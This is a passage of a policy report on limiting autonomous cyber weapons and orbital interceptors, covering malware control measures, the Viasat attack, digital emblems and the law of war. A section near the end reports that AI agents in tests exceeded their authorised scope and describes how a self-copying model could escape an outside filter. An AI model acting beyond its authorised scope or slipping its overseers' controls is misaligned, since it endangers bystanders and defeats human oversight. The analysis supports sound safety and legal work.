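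These counts leave out most of the dangerous pieces, because trackers can usually follow objects in low orbit only if they are larger than about 10 centimetres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* puts the number of pieces larger than one centimetre, from all sources, at more than 1.2 million. At 10 kilometres per second, a typical collision speed in low orbit, an aluminium ball one centimetre across, weighing about 1.4 grams, has as much energy as a 1.5-tonne car travelling at 35 km/h.

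Debris can also create more debris when it collides with other objects. Rowe's condition for worms roughly applies here, with collisions in place of infections, so above the threshold the amount of debris keeps growing even if nobody launches anything else. This chain of collisions would take years or decades because collisions are rare.

A fight in orbit can happen without producing debris. The two Chinese satellites that probably touched in 2010 were moving at a few metres per second relative to each other, and trackers found no fragments. Jamming a satellite or towing it away could also leave no debris. The danger of debris comes mainly from high-speed impacts and explosions, which is why several governments have pledged not to carry out destructive tests.

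### The attack on Viasat

The best-documented attack on a space service targeted equipment on the ground. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, tens of thousands of modems across Europe began to lose their connection to KA-SAT, an internet satellite owned by the American company Viasat. The attackers had broken into the ground network that manages the modems and used it to overwrite data in the modems' memory. The satellite itself continued to work normally.

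In May 2022, the European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia for the attack. Ukraine's armed forces used the service, and the timing suggests that the attackers wanted to disrupt military communications during the invasion. It is unclear how far they succeeded. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, first spoke of a huge loss of communications, but later said the military had used the satellite link mainly as a backup.

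The harm to civilians is easier to establish. Several thousand customers in Ukraine lost their connection, as did tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe, including nearly 9,000 subscribers of one French provider. The German manufacturer Enercon lost remote monitoring and control of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany and other parts of central Europe, with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts. Viasat had to ship almost 30,000 replacement modems in the first month or so.

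The turbines were civilian machines and not the target of the attack. Their autonomy limited the damage, because they could keep producing electricity without the link. But if one developed a fault, engineers could not reset it remotely and might have to travel to it.

There is no public evidence that an autonomous system chose the targets or ran the attack. The case matters here because a military and thousands of civilians shared one service, much as NotPetya's victims shared an accounting program. The attackers could have tried to disable only modems in Ukraine, but either they did not try or they failed.

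Later attackers may have made even simpler mistakes. Samson and Brett report that the two sides in the war in Ukraine carried out 161 cyber operations against 72 organisations in the space sector between February 2022 and March 2025. After the Finnish company ICEYE agreed to supply Ukraine with radar images, a pro-Russian group called for an attack on ICEYE's website but published an address that belonged to ESA. The group may have meant to attack ESA, or it may have misunderstood how the two organisations were connected. An automated attacker that took its target from the post would have repeated any error in it.

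### Interceptors in orbit

The United States is planning weapons that might have to fire from orbit within seconds. President Trump announced a missile defence called Golden Dome in May 2025 and put Guetlein in charge. The plan includes orbiting interceptors that would hit enemy missiles soon after launch. Samson and Brett wrote in April 2026 that the government had awarded at least one contract for prototypes but had released little information about the system. It is therefore unclear how autonomous the interceptors would be.

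Spacecraft that intercept missiles have little time to act, which is a reason to give them a lot of freedom. A long-range missile's engines burn for only about three to five minutes. Suppose they burn for 180 seconds, sensors need 45 seconds to detect and track the missile, and an interceptor flies at 4 kilometres per second. The interceptor can then reach a missile up to 540 kilometres away (135 × 4) before its engines stop. If a person takes 30 seconds to approve the shot, the range falls to 420 kilometres. Each interceptor then covers about 40% less area, so the system needs roughly 65% more interceptors to cover the same region, which would make human approval expensive. This example ignores the time an interceptor needs to accelerate.

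Such interceptors could also lead to a confrontation between autonomous spacecraft, which nobody has yet seen. A weapon that can hit a rising missile might also be able to hit a satellite, so a rival would have a reason to place its own spacecraft nearby. An interceptor might then have to classify an approaching craft as an inspector or an attacker.

A mistaken launch warning would be even more dangerous. Rockets that carry satellites or astronauts produce hot exhaust, like missiles, and the Space Force reports that China alone is aiming for 140 launches in 2026, or one every two to three days. Countries usually announce launches in advance, and the launch site and flight path help distinguish a space rocket from a missile. But a target check would have to combine this information correctly within a minute or two for every launch, and a missed announcement or a schedule change could make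 a civilian rocket look like an attack.

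## Can limits on targets and spread be built into the systems?

An interceptor in orbit that has a minute or two to classify a rocket can apply only the limits its makers built in beforehand. The same is true of a program that has lost contact with its operators inside an enemy network. Bellovin, Landau and Lin, three American researchers on computer security and policy, argued in 2017 that software can distinguish its target from everything else. They accept that early worms hit computers everywhere, but point out that the worms' creators wanted them to spread widely. They conclude that cyber weapons as a class are capable of discriminate use, which is a test in the US military's law of war manual.

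### Two conditions and the intelligence they need

Bellovin, Landau and Lin set two conditions for a weapon that can discriminate. The attacker must be able to direct it against explicitly designated targets. When it hits one, it must do as little significant harm as possible to anything else.

To meet the first condition, the attacker needs to know in detail where the target is on the network and what distinguishes it, such as the model and arrangement of the attached equipment. The program then compares each machine it reaches with this description. Serial numbers are especially good evidence, because no other machine should have the same ones.

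To meet the second condition, an attacker must know everything that depends on the target. Suppose an attacker disables a mail server that the enemy's foreign ministry uses. If the health ministry uses the same server, its staff lose their email too. Partial damage can be worse than destruction, since other computers may detect a dead connection but keep working with corrupted data. An attacker can watch the surrounding computers for side effects, but only if it knows that they depend on the target.

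As evidence, Bellovin, Landau and Lin discuss attacks on Estonia, Georgia, Iran's centrifuges and the film company Sony, none of which did significant damage beyond its targets. The attackers in Estonia and Georgia flooded websites with traffic, and at Sony people explored the network for months before destroying anything. Only Stuxnet, the worm used against the centrifuges, had to find its target without an operator, and its makers had exceptional knowledge of the plant. These cases show that cyber weapons are not always indiscriminate, but they are weak evidence about how often attackers will be precise. Precision also does not make a target lawful, and the targets in Estonia included banks and news sites.

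Dave Aitel, the founder of the security company Immunity, criticised a preliminary version of the argument in *A Peer Review of the Latest Bellovin Paper on Cyber Weapons* (2016). He objected mainly that the argument's definition of a cyber weapon covers software that steals data as well as software that destroys it. He thought no coherent policy could follow from a definition that mixed spying with attack. The published version gives the two activities different names but still treats both as uses of a cyber weapon.

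Aitel also argued that targets in cyberspace are often a matter of probability. "People who visit this website" is a clear description, but nobody knows beforehand who or how many they will be. Network addresses are also uncertain, because several people can share one and it may belong to someone else the next day. Bellovin, Landau and Lin largely concede the point about addresses, so they want the program to check its surroundings again when it arrives.

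Aitel did not dispute that software can discriminate. He thought that modern attack tools already make very fine distinctions, if only to stay hidden.

### Limits in malware since 1982

*A Control Measure Framework to Limit Collateral Damage* (Raymond, Conti and colleagues, 2013) supports Aitel on this point. The researchers, from the West Point military academy, US Cyber Command and a security company, examined 18 malicious programs from 1982 to 2012 for features that restricted their spread or effects. Even the oldest, an Apple II virus called Elk Cloner, ran its payload only on every fiftieth start. The payload is the part of a program that produces the intended effect, not the part that gets it into the machine.

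Raymond and colleagues call a control passive if the program itself decides based on what it observes, and active if an outside person or server decides. A hybrid control combines the two, for example when a program checks its surroundings and then asks for instructions. The table applies this classification to the main tools.

| Tool | Kind | What it limits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target check | Passive | Which machines the program harms | Outdated intelligence, lookalikes, disguise |
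| Payload that unlocks only on the intended machine | Passive | Which machines the program harms | The target changes, or other machines match it |
| Copy or generation limit | Passive | How far the program spreads | Faulty counters, or a limit on each copy but not on the total |
| Expiry date or time window | Passive | When the program acts or spreads | Wrong or altered clocks |
| Geographic limit | Passive | Where the system acts | False position signals, misleading network addresses |
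| Stop command | Active | Further action after release | Cut communications, or use by someone else |
| Human approval | Active or hybrid | Each attack, or each stage of it | Cut communications, haste, false reports |

Criminals and vandals wrote many of the programs in the survey, and many of the controls protected the author rather than bystanders. The Storm Worm shut down when it detected signs that researchers were analysing it. The first version of the Conficker worm avoided computers with Ukrainian settings, perhaps because its authors did not want trouble with the local police. The survey is therefore good evidence that limits are easy to write, but weaker evidence that they will protect civilians.

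**Unlocking payloads.** An ordinary target check contains a description of the target, which analysts can read and an enemy can imitate. The makers of Gauss, spyware discovered in 2012, encrypted its payload instead. The program calculated a key from details of the computer it was on, and the key worked only if those details were the right ones. Security researchers had still not decrypted the payload when Raymond and colleagues wrote.

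This design usually fails safely, because an error leaves the payload locked. But a routine software update on the target could make the weapon useless, and if many computers share the details that unlock the payload, it would unlock on all of them. Encryption also does not limit spread. A hospital that found such a program could not tell what it was for, so it would have to treat the program as dangerous.

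**Copy and generation limits.** The Morris worm of 1988 checked whether a computer already had a copy before infecting it. Owners could have blocked the worm by faking the sign of infection, so its author made it ignore the check one time in seven. Copies then piled up on the same machines and slowed much of the early internet. The worm infected about 6,000 computers, or a tenth of the network.

Melissa, an email virus from 1999, sent itself to only 50 addresses from each victim's address book. This did not cap the total, just as a limit of three copies per machine can still allow tens of thousands of copies. A limit on generations would cap it, but the attacker has to guess how many steps away the target is. If the guess is too low, the program stops spreading before it reaches the target, so the attacker has a reason to set a high limit. Raymond and colleagues also report that two of Stuxnet's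 limits did not work, although Langner rejects the idea that a programming error let the worm out.

**Expiry dates and time windows** depend on each machine's clock. Code Red, for example, revived on servers whose clocks were wrong. An opponent can also change a clock. The Michelangelo virus deleted data only on 6 March, so an owner could avoid the damage by making the computer's calendar skip that day. Someone who wanted to keep an expired worm spreading could set clocks back. Some landmines expire when their battery runs down, which an opponent cannot prevent by changing a clock.

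**Geographic limits.** A drone can be programmed not to attack outside a set area, but this works only if it can determine its position correctly. In June 2017, satellite navigation showed about 20 ships in the Black Sea as being at an inland airport, probably because someone was transmitting false signals. A drone that relied on such signals might treat a town outside its permitted area as if it were inside. Fuel is a more dependable limit because an enemy cannot increase the supply remotely.

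Software usually has to infer its location from network addresses or language settings, which are poor guides to who owns a computer. In *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (2018), a report on a NATO workshop, Kott, Thomas and colleagues cite Stuxnet and warn that even a network with no outside connection is an unreliable boundary. They recommend that a system's reach never exceed what its mission needs.

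**Stop commands.** The operators of Flame, another spying program from 2012, could send a module that erased the program from an infected computer. A stop command works only on copies it can reach, so a defender who blocks the connection may keep the malware running.

The opposite problem is that someone else may find the stop signal. In May 2017 a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered a web address he had found in the code of the WannaCry worm, and copies that could reach the address stopped spreading. This was fortunate for the victims, but no army would want a weapon its enemy could switch off. An army would probably require the stop signal to carry a cryptographic signature that only its own commanders could produce. Nobody else could then stop the weapon if those commanders were unable or unwilling to.

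**Human approval.** Given time to look, a person can notice things that the programmers never thought of. The designers have to decide what the weapon does when its link to that person fails. If it stops, the enemy can defeat it by jamming the link. If it continues, it acts without approval in the conditions where a mistake is hardest to correct. Even when the link works, the person may rely on the system's own mistaken report, as Patriot crews did.

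### What happens to the limits when someone reuses the code

Unlike a bomb, a program may leave a usable copy with its victim. Anyone who reuses that copy can remove the target check and the expiry date, so the original maker's limits do not protect anyone from a later attack.

Bellovin, Landau and Lin suggested that attackers delete the part of their code that broke into the computer, encrypt the rest, and reveal the flaw after using it so that everyone can repair it. Aitel was unconvinced because nobody had turned Stuxnet's code into another Stuxnet by 2016, and he knew of no serious harm from the published source code of Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company. He also doubted that publishing flaws makes computers safer.

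Events in 2017 weakened the first objection but partly supported the second. WannaCry and NotPetya both used attack code that the US National Security Agency had reportedly developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had posted online. The group got the code through a leak, not from a victim's computer, but it harmed outsiders in the same way. Microsoft had issued a patch a month before the code appeared, but many computer owners had not installed it when the attacks began.

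### Why a good check fails when targets are rare

Even without an opponent, a target check that is nearly always right can select mostly wrong targets. Suppose that a program searches 100,000 machines, of which 100 are lawful targets. The check is right 99% of the time, both for targets and for other machines:

- Of the 100 lawful targets, it selects 99.
- Of the 99,900 other machines, it wrongly selects 1%, or 999.

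The program therefore selects 1,098 machines, and 999 of them (91%) are not targets. The check is rarely wrong about any one machine, but so many machines are not targets that its wrong selections outnumber its correct ones.

Narrowing the search area beforehand changes the result far more than one might expect. The table's figures depend on the smaller areas still containing all 100 lawful targets and on the check staying equally accurate.

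| Machines searched | Lawful targets selected | Other machines selected | Share of selections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 99 | 999 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99 | 9 | 8% |

To match the last row's result while still searching all 100,000 machines, the check could misidentify only about one non-target in 11,000, which would make it about 111 times less likely to make that mistake. Good intelligence about where to look can therefore help more than a better check.

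Narrowing the area has its own risks. If the intelligence is wrong, the smaller area may contain few targets or none, and nearly every selection will be a mistake. Even in a well-chosen area, the other machines may resemble the targets more than random machines do. A clinic on a military base, for example, might use the same equipment and software as the headquarters next door. If the check wrongly selects 5% of the 900 non-targets in the area of 1,000 machines, it selects 45 of them, and 31% of its selections are wrong.

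The example also shows why spread and targeting are hard to treat separately. A worm that leaves its intended network reaches many more machines but few if any new targets, so a larger share of its selections are wrong even if the check stays the same. Stuxnet reached about 100,000 computers, and researchers know of no machinery that it sabotaged outside Natanz. A check with a 1% error rate would have wrongly selected about 1,000 of those computers.

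### Copying only between friendly computers

Defenders have an advantage here because they own the machines their programs run on. From 2016 to 2019, a NATO research group worked on a design for the kind of defensive agent that Kott and Stump imagined on a jammed vehicle. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) specifies that the agent normally stays on the computer where a person or an authorised process installed it. Like Kott and Stump's agent, it may copy itself only in exceptional cases and only between friendly computers. The design limits these exceptions to cases of military necessity.

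Someone first has to turn "military necessity" into conditions that a program can test. The agent must then establish that the other computer is friendly. Kott and colleagues propose that computers prove their identity with cryptographic keys, because an address is not enough.

Distributing the keys is difficult when units often lose contact. One method is to give each device a random selection from a large pool in advance, so that any two devices will probably share a key. If each device holds 100 keys from a pool of 10,000, the chance is about 64%. But an enemy that captures a vehicle also gets its 100 keys and can use them to pose as a friend. The owners can cancel captured keys, but a unit without a radio link will not receive the cancellation.

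A valid key also does not mean that a computer is safe. The agent is meant to fight enemy malware on friendly computers, and an infected computer still has its keys. Kott and colleagues therefore want each machine to prove that nobody has altered its software, a procedure called attestation. A common security chip can measure the software when the computer starts, but it does not detect later changes. The researchers write that the agent will need new techniques for this, and ways to recognise fake agents that join the group to influence its decisions.

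The emergency measures can conflict with the copying rule. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Theron, Kott and colleagues, 2018) lists safety measures that include calling a human supervisor, switching to a fail-safe mode, moving elsewhere when attacked, and self-destructing as a last resort. An enemy who knew this could attack an agent to make it move. The NATO workshop considered storing the agent's rules separately and having it destroy itself if anyone changed them. That would stop an altered agent, but it would also let an enemy remove a defending agent by tampering with one rule.

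The copying rule is probably most reliable if the receiving computers enforce it. A friendly computer can refuse any copy that doesn't have both a valid signature and a current authorisation, even if the agent that sends it is faulty. Civilian computers outside the network don't make these checks. An attacking worm has to enter machines whose owners want to keep it out, so its limits must be built into the worm itself.

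### A red cross for computers

Attacking software could avoid protected computers more easily if those computers carried a mark. Code Red used a crude version of this and did not infect servers that contained a file with a certain name. Bellovin, Landau and Lin considered a special file for hospitals, as well as a published list of their network addresses. But an army could put the file on its own computers, and a program might reveal itself if it had to enter a machine to look for the file.

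The ICRC has been working on a better mark, the digital emblem, since 2020. Its *Towards a 'digital emblem'* (2022) describes early proposals to attach the mark to a domain name, such as a hospital's web address, or to an IP address. The ICRC later chose a system called the Authentic Digital Emblem, according to its *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*.

Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Emblems*, a draft of technical requirements, set out what such a system has to do. For a hospital's server, it would work roughly like this:

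1. A state or another authority that international law recognises authorises the hospital to use the emblem.
2. The hospital issues a digital statement that names the protected service and the kind of emblem. A cryptographic signature makes forgery detectable.
3. Before an attack, the attacker's software looks up the service's name and retrieves the emblem, for example from the domain name system, the internet's directory of names.
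4. The software verifies the signature and the authorisation, and confirms that the emblem belongs to this service. If everything is valid, it leaves the service alone.

Fainchtein and colleagues require that the hospital be unable to detect a check for its emblem, because attackers would be unlikely to look for one if doing so warned their target. A directory lookup helps because the software can check without entering the machine, although whoever runs the directory might still notice the request. The hospital must also be able to remove the emblem without a trace, since some attackers may use it to find vulnerable victims.

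The signature prevents simple forgery, but a government could still falsely authorise the emblem for a command server. Thieves could also steal a hospital's key, so the draft calls for a way to cancel keys or for credentials that expire quickly. If an attacker has good intelligence that a marked server is military, its software needs a rule for choosing between the emblem and the intelligence. Each proven case of misuse would give attackers a reason to ignore genuine emblems.

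The emblem's coverage is also limited. It is for services used solely for a protected purpose, which may exclude computers that a hospital shares with others. Fainchtein and colleagues also acknowledge that some equipment has no domain name. NotPetya spread through companies' internal networks, where a worm may reach many such machines.

The emblem cannot block an attack, and its supporters do not claim that it can. Philippe Stoll, who works on the project, told Swissinfo's *How do the Geneva conventions work in a cyber war?* that attackers "won't be able to say, 'I didn't know.'" The draft supports the slightly weaker claim that records could show a valid emblem was available at the time of an attack. If checking for the emblem is undetectable, the records cannot show that the attacker checked for it.

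As of November 2026 the emblem was still a prototype. The ICRC presented it in Geneva on 9 July with ETH Zurich, the Swiss university that helped to develop it. *Red Cross plans digital emblem to protect humanitarian services from cyberattacks* (Taştan Sevinç, 2026) reports that several national Red Cross societies have tested the emblem, and that more tests and international technical standards come next. The ICRC also presented the project at an internet conference in Wuzhen, China, on 2 November, according to *The Digital Emblem* (ICRC, 2026).

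Work on the standards is moving slowly. The IETF, a body that writes technical standards for the internet, plans to finish the requirements first, then an overall design, and then the protocol that software would use. Its working group had scheduled the final review of the requirements for November 2025, but they were still a draft in July 2026.

### When an AI model has to obey the limit

Fixed code applies a limit the same way whenever the conditions are the same. Analysts could read Stuxnet's target check and work out what would satisfy it. An AI model usually receives its limits as written instructions, which it has to interpret together with its task and everything else it reads. No line of code corresponds to the limit, so nobody can confirm by inspection that it will hold. In tests, agents have exceeded their authorised scope.

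Developers depend on testing, and it takes many trials to show that failures are rare. If a model keeps to its limits in all of 30,000 independent tests, the testers can be about 95% confident that it would break them in fewer than one in 10,000 similar cases. That estimate may not hold against an opponent, who will look for cases unlike the ones tested.

Several models could vote on each target, an approach that the NATO workshop considered for autonomous agents in general. If each of three models errs in 1% of cases, for unrelated reasons, the majority will be wrong in about 0.03%. But three copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so the benefit could be much smaller.

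Putting the limit outside the model is more dependable. The workshop report suggests physically separating a system's lethal equipment from the software that learns. Similarly, a cyber agent could include a simple program with fixed rules that passes on the model's commands only if they go to approved addresses. The model might still misidentify a machine, but it could not reach one at an unapproved address. Kott and colleagues treat restriction as the first design decision, but they report that some researchers would rather let a system learn freely until simulations have shown what it can do.

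An outside filter works only while the model runs on hardware that its users control, because every command then has to pass through the filter. If the model copies itself to captured machines, as the Toronto worm was meant to do, it can act without passing through the filter and may be able to rewrite any limits built into it. A model kept on its users' servers stops when the enemy cuts the link. This protects bystanders, although commanders may dislike it.

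A fixed list of targets can become outdated, for example when a clinic moves into a listed building, but a model might recognise patient records and stop. Designers could let the model reject approved targets but never add new ones. Its mistakes would then mostly make the attacker miss a legitimate target, although an enemy could still plant false records to protect a command post. Fixed code should still check a digital emblem's signature, because a persuasive message might convince a model to accept a forged emblem but cannot change the result of the code's check.

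## What does the existing law of war require?

The law of war already forbids attacks on hospitals, so a digital emblem would give them no new legal protection. The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. These rules do not mention autonomous systems, and they require judgements that a machine may be unable to make. Anyone applying them to such systems therefore has to ask who makes each judgement, when, and with what information.

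### When the law of war applies

Most of the law of war applies only during an armed conflict. Almost any use of armed force between states counts as one. If one side is an armed group, the fighting counts only if the group is organised and the fighting is fairly intense.

Michael Schmitt, an American specialist in this law, contrasts two waves of cyberattacks in *Law of Cyber Targeting* (2015). The law of war did not apply to the 2007 attacks on Estonia, which followed a dispute over a Soviet-era statue, because no states were fighting. It did apply to the 2008 attacks on Georgia because they took place during Georgia's war with Russia, even though civilians launched most of them and they caused no physical damage.

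By this test, the law of war does not cover most of the incidents with AI agents in 2025 and 2026. Criminals' agents, the GTG-1002 spying campaign and the break-ins during AI companies' tests fall under criminal law or the peacetime rules between states. The law of war does cover NotPetya and the Viasat attack, because Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014. It also covers the operations that the United States, Britain and Australia have acknowledged carrying out against the Islamic State group (Gisel, Rodenhäuser and Dörmann, 2020, *Twenty Years On*). Some of these disrupted the group's drones, according to *The Future Digital Battlefield and Challenges for Humanitarian Protection* (Lahmann, 2022).

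Lawyers disagree about whether a cyber operation can start an armed conflict by itself. The best-known guide, the *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* (2017), edited by Schmitt, gives the opinions of a group of experts rather than the views of states. The experts could not agree on whether even Stuxnet's physical damage would have been enough.

### Which states the rules bind

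China, Russia, Ukraine, Britain, France and Germany are parties to Additional Protocol I, but the United States, India, Israel, Iran, Pakistan and Turkey are not. States outside the treaty still have to obey customary law, which consists of rules that states generally follow because they consider them binding. Distinction, proportionality and precautions are part of customary law, as Biggio and Kastelic (2026) note in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research.

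The disagreements are mostly about details. For example, under Article 52, an attacker who is unsure whether a house or school has a military use must presume that it does not. Until 2023, the US military's law of war manual stated that customary law included no such presumption. The Pentagon added a similar one to the manual that year.

The duty to review new weapons under Article 36 is less settled. According to *Scenario 22*, part of an online legal guide from the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, the manual's experts were split on whether this duty is part of customary law. They agreed that every state must ensure its cyber weapons comply with the law. The United States reviews its new weapons under its own policy.

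### Who has to judge, and when

The table sets out the main judgements in the order in which they arise.

| Rule | What someone must judge | Who and when | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Whether the law would forbid the weapon in some or all circumstances | The state, while it develops, buys or adopts the weapon | Design, tests and expected use |
| Article 52 | Whether the target contributes effectively to military action, and whether destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage | Planners and commanders, before launch | Intelligence about the target |
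| Articles 51 and 57 | Whether they can direct the attack and limit its effects, and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive | Planners and commanders, before launch | Forecasts of the effects |
| Article 57 | Whether new facts mean the attack must stop | Anyone able to stop it, until it ends | Whatever becomes apparent |

The lawfulness of these decisions depends on the information reasonably available at the time, as Britain stated when it ratified the Protocol. Whether an attack harms civilians therefore does not by itself determine whether it was lawful.

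The duty to stop an attack is the hardest for autonomous systems. Article 57 assigns the earlier precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but it does not name anyone who must cancel one. The natural reading is that the duty falls on anybody able to cancel the attack. If nobody can, whoever decides to launch it has to take account of everything that might change afterwards. That is harder with a worm, which can run for months, than with an artillery shell, which cannot be recalled either but lands within a minute or two, before much changes.

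Weapons reviews also become harder. A review covers a weapon's normal or expected use, but a system that learns may soon differ from the version reviewers tested. The CCDCOE suggests placing a legal adviser close to cyber operations, because cyber tools are often tailored to a single target. This works if the tool is finished before the operation, but if an AI agent writes its attack code during the operation, the agent might use it before a lawyer sees it.

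Some scholars argue that computer code is never a weapon or "means" of warfare, only a "method", because it does harm indirectly by giving instructions to another machine. A state outside the Protocol might use this argument to claim that it need not hold a formal review, but it would gain little in practice, since all the other rules would still apply to the operation.

### A worm that damages only military controllers

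Suppose state A is at war with state B and wants to destroy the controllers that turn B's air-defence radars. A's engineers write a worm that checks for these controllers before doing any damage. They expect it to infect 50,000 civilian computers in B and in neutral state C on the way, without harming them.

The planners first have to confirm that the radars are military objectives, which is easy here, and then decide whether the attack is indiscriminate. If the target check works, they have directed the damage at a specific military objective. It is less clear whether they have limited the worm's effects as the law requires, because its spread is also an effect.

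The *Tallinn Manual* treats malware as unlawful if it inevitably does harm in civilian networks and the attacker cannot control the harm. Spread that causes only inconvenience does not count as harm, so State A's worm could be lawful even if it reached computers all over the world.

This reasoning depends on a forecast that the worm will be harmless. A hospital that finds the worm may shut down its scanners as a precaution, and the planners should count that reaction if they can foresee it. According to *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, from the same CCDCOE guide, several states, including Denmark, Switzerland and the United States, consider foreseeable indirect effects when they decide whether an operation is an attack. One such effect is the death of intensive-care patients after a cyber operation cuts off a hospital's electricity.

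The attack must also be proportionate. Suppose that 500 of the civilian computers run the same model of controller, and the target check wrongly selects 1% of them. The worm would destroy about five civilian controllers. That harm is probably not excessive compared with blinding an air-defence network if the controllers run bakery ovens, but it may well be if they run a city's water pumps. The Protocol sets no numerical limit, so the planners need to know roughly what the controllers do. If they have no idea, they cannot make the judgement the law requires and should not release the worm.

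The CCDCOE's *Scenario 28* describes a similar case, in which the operators restrict their self-spreading malware to military consoles but still see a moderate likelihood that it will damage civilian ones, most of them in a third country. The wording of Article 51 does not limit the protected civilians to those in the enemy's country, so the planners should count harm in state C as well.

Attackers must also take all feasible precautions in choosing how to attack. They should have an agent install the program directly, if possible, rather than use a worm. If they need a worm, they should limit its generations and give it an expiry date. If they learn a week later that a manufacturer has put the same controllers into dialysis machines, they must reassess the attack and stop it if the expected harm has become excessive. They could not stop a worm that had no stop command.

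### A swarm of interceptors over a town

In the second case, 40 enemy drones approach a town at night, and the defenders release interceptors that select their own targets. The Protocol's definition of attacks includes violence in defence, so the defenders have to take precautions too.

The drones are clearly military objectives. The main dangers to civilians are falling wreckage and mistaken identity. Suppose wreckage from one in 20 interceptions over the town injures one person. Forty interceptions there would injure two people on average, whereas interceptions over the fields might injure nobody. The officer in charge should therefore set the swarm to engage the drones before they reach the town, if possible.

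Whether two expected injuries are excessive depends on what the drones are for. If they carry explosives meant for the town, shooting them down protects far more people than it hurts. Proportionality compares civilian harm with military advantage, and saving civilians is not obviously a military advantage, but it would be perverse to read the rule as forbidding a defence that reduces the total harm. If the drones only take photographs, the defenders must weigh the two injuries against the value of stopping the reconnaissance. A swarm that cannot distinguish the two types of drone cannot make this comparison, so the officer must make it beforehand for every type the swarm might attack.

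It is also unclear how much of the night's fighting one judgement can cover. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that military advantage means the advantage from the attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. An officer might therefore assess the whole night's fighting in advance. But that assessment would soon be out of date if, for example, rescue helicopters took off after the first strikes. Limiting the swarm to a small area of sky and half an hour of flight would make someone repeat the assessment.

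If an enemy medical helicopter strays over the town and the defenders recognise it, Article 27 requires them to make all reasonable efforts to order it to land, or to protect their interests in some other way. They must also give it time to comply before they attack. An interceptor that cannot send such an order needs a person who can stop it from attacking. The defenders must also avoid placing military objectives in densely populated areas, as far as they can, so they should launch the swarm from outside the town.

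### Disabling systems and deleting data

State A's worm destroyed equipment, which everyone would call an attack. If it had only switched the controllers off, states would disagree about whether it was an attack. The distinction matters because the rules on proportionality, and most of the rules on precautions, apply only to attacks. Other military operations are subject to looser duties, such as taking "constant care" to spare civilians.

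By the end of 2025, 36 states had published their views on international law in cyberspace. Biggio and Kastelic found that 24 of them mentioned the meaning of "attack", but only 11 addressed the question of data.

| Question | No | Yes | Undecided or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can disabling a system without physical damage be an "attack"? | 6 states, including Israel, Denmark, Britain and Australia | 12 states, including France, Germany, Japan and Ireland | 6 states |
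| Is data an "object"? | 2 states: Israel and Denmark | 7 states, including France, Germany, Austria, Colombia and Costa Rica | 2 states |

Some of these classifications are uncertain. Britain requires effects the same as or similar to those of a physical attack, which is open to argument. New Zealand counts "loss of functionality, equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". Biggio and Kastelic therefore place New Zealand among the six, while the CCDCOE places it on the other side. The United States lists factors to consider, including "kinetic or non-kinetic effects", but does not settle the question.

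Israel argues that physical damage has always been part of the definition of an attack. It says armies have never treated certain kinds of electronic warfare, psychological operations or economic sanctions as attacks, although these can disrupt civilian life. Israel does count indirect damage, for example if cutting the power at a military airfield is likely to make an aircraft crash. Ireland replies that under this narrow reading, an operation that shuts down a civilian electricity or banking network might not be covered by the main rules that protect civilians.

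France regards an operation as an attack if the target stops providing its service and the other side must act to restore it, such as by reinstalling a network. It does not count flooding a propaganda website with traffic as an attack, because it considers this similar to jamming a broadcast. The French test largely answers Israel's point about electronic warfare, since a jammed radio works again when the jamming stops.

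Whether disabling Viasat's modems was an attack under the law of war depends on the definition. Viasat found no physical damage and reported that a factory reset could restore the modems, although it sent out many replacements. Disabling them was probably not an attack under Israel's test, but it was under France's, because somebody had to repair or replace each one. Under France's test, the attackers would therefore have had to weigh the expected damage to thousands of civilian customers' modems against the military advantage.

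There is a similar argument about whether data counts as an "object". The narrow view is that an object has to be visible and tangible. The ICRC replies that it would defeat the purpose of the law to give essential civilian data, such as medical and tax records, less protection than other civilian objects. Biggio and Kastelic give the example of malware that deletes data in a military data centre and a civilian one without damaging either building. If data counts as an object, the attacker has to count the loss of the civilian records as damage, and malware that spread uncontrollably through both sets of data would be indiscriminate. The deletion would not be an attack at all under the narrow view.

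Their example goes too far in suggesting that the narrow reading also removes the duty of distinction. That duty covers all military operations, as they acknowledge elsewhere and as the CCDCOE's *Military objectives* confirms. Under either reading, an army is probably forbidden to target a civilian social security system. The dispute matters most for civilians harmed by an operation aimed at something else, which is the usual danger with a worm.

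### Satellites with military and civilian users

Additional Protocol I does not mention spacecraft. Its rules on attacks cover warfare on land, at sea or in the air that may affect civilians on land, so the treaty arguably does not cover a fight between satellites unless it affects people on the ground. Customary law has no such limit. In 1996 the International Court of Justice held that the principles of the law of war apply to all forms of warfare and all kinds of weapons, including future ones. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also subjects activities in space to international law. It bans placing nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but does not ban conventional or autonomous weapons there.

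A commercial satellite can become a military objective if an army uses it. In October 2022 a Russian diplomat told the United Nations that "quasi-civilian" satellites might be a legitimate target for retaliation. Retaliation would not justify an attack, because Article 52 forbids reprisals against civilian objects. To attack a satellite lawfully, Russia would have to show that it made an effective contribution to military action and that disabling it would bring a definite advantage at that time.

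This is hard to show for one satellite among thousands. Each Starlink satellite is over a battlefield for only a few minutes at a time, and others soon replace it, so destroying one might bring hardly any advantage. Destroying hundreds might bring an advantage, but would also create a huge amount of debris.

Even if a shared satellite is a lawful target, the attacker still has to consider its civilian users. Losing an internet connection may not count as harm under the narrow reading, but deaths would count if the attacker could foresee that emergency calls would fail. If jamming would give the same military advantage as a collision, the duty to minimise civilian harm favours jamming. An autonomous bodyguard satellite would need instructions to prefer jamming in such cases.

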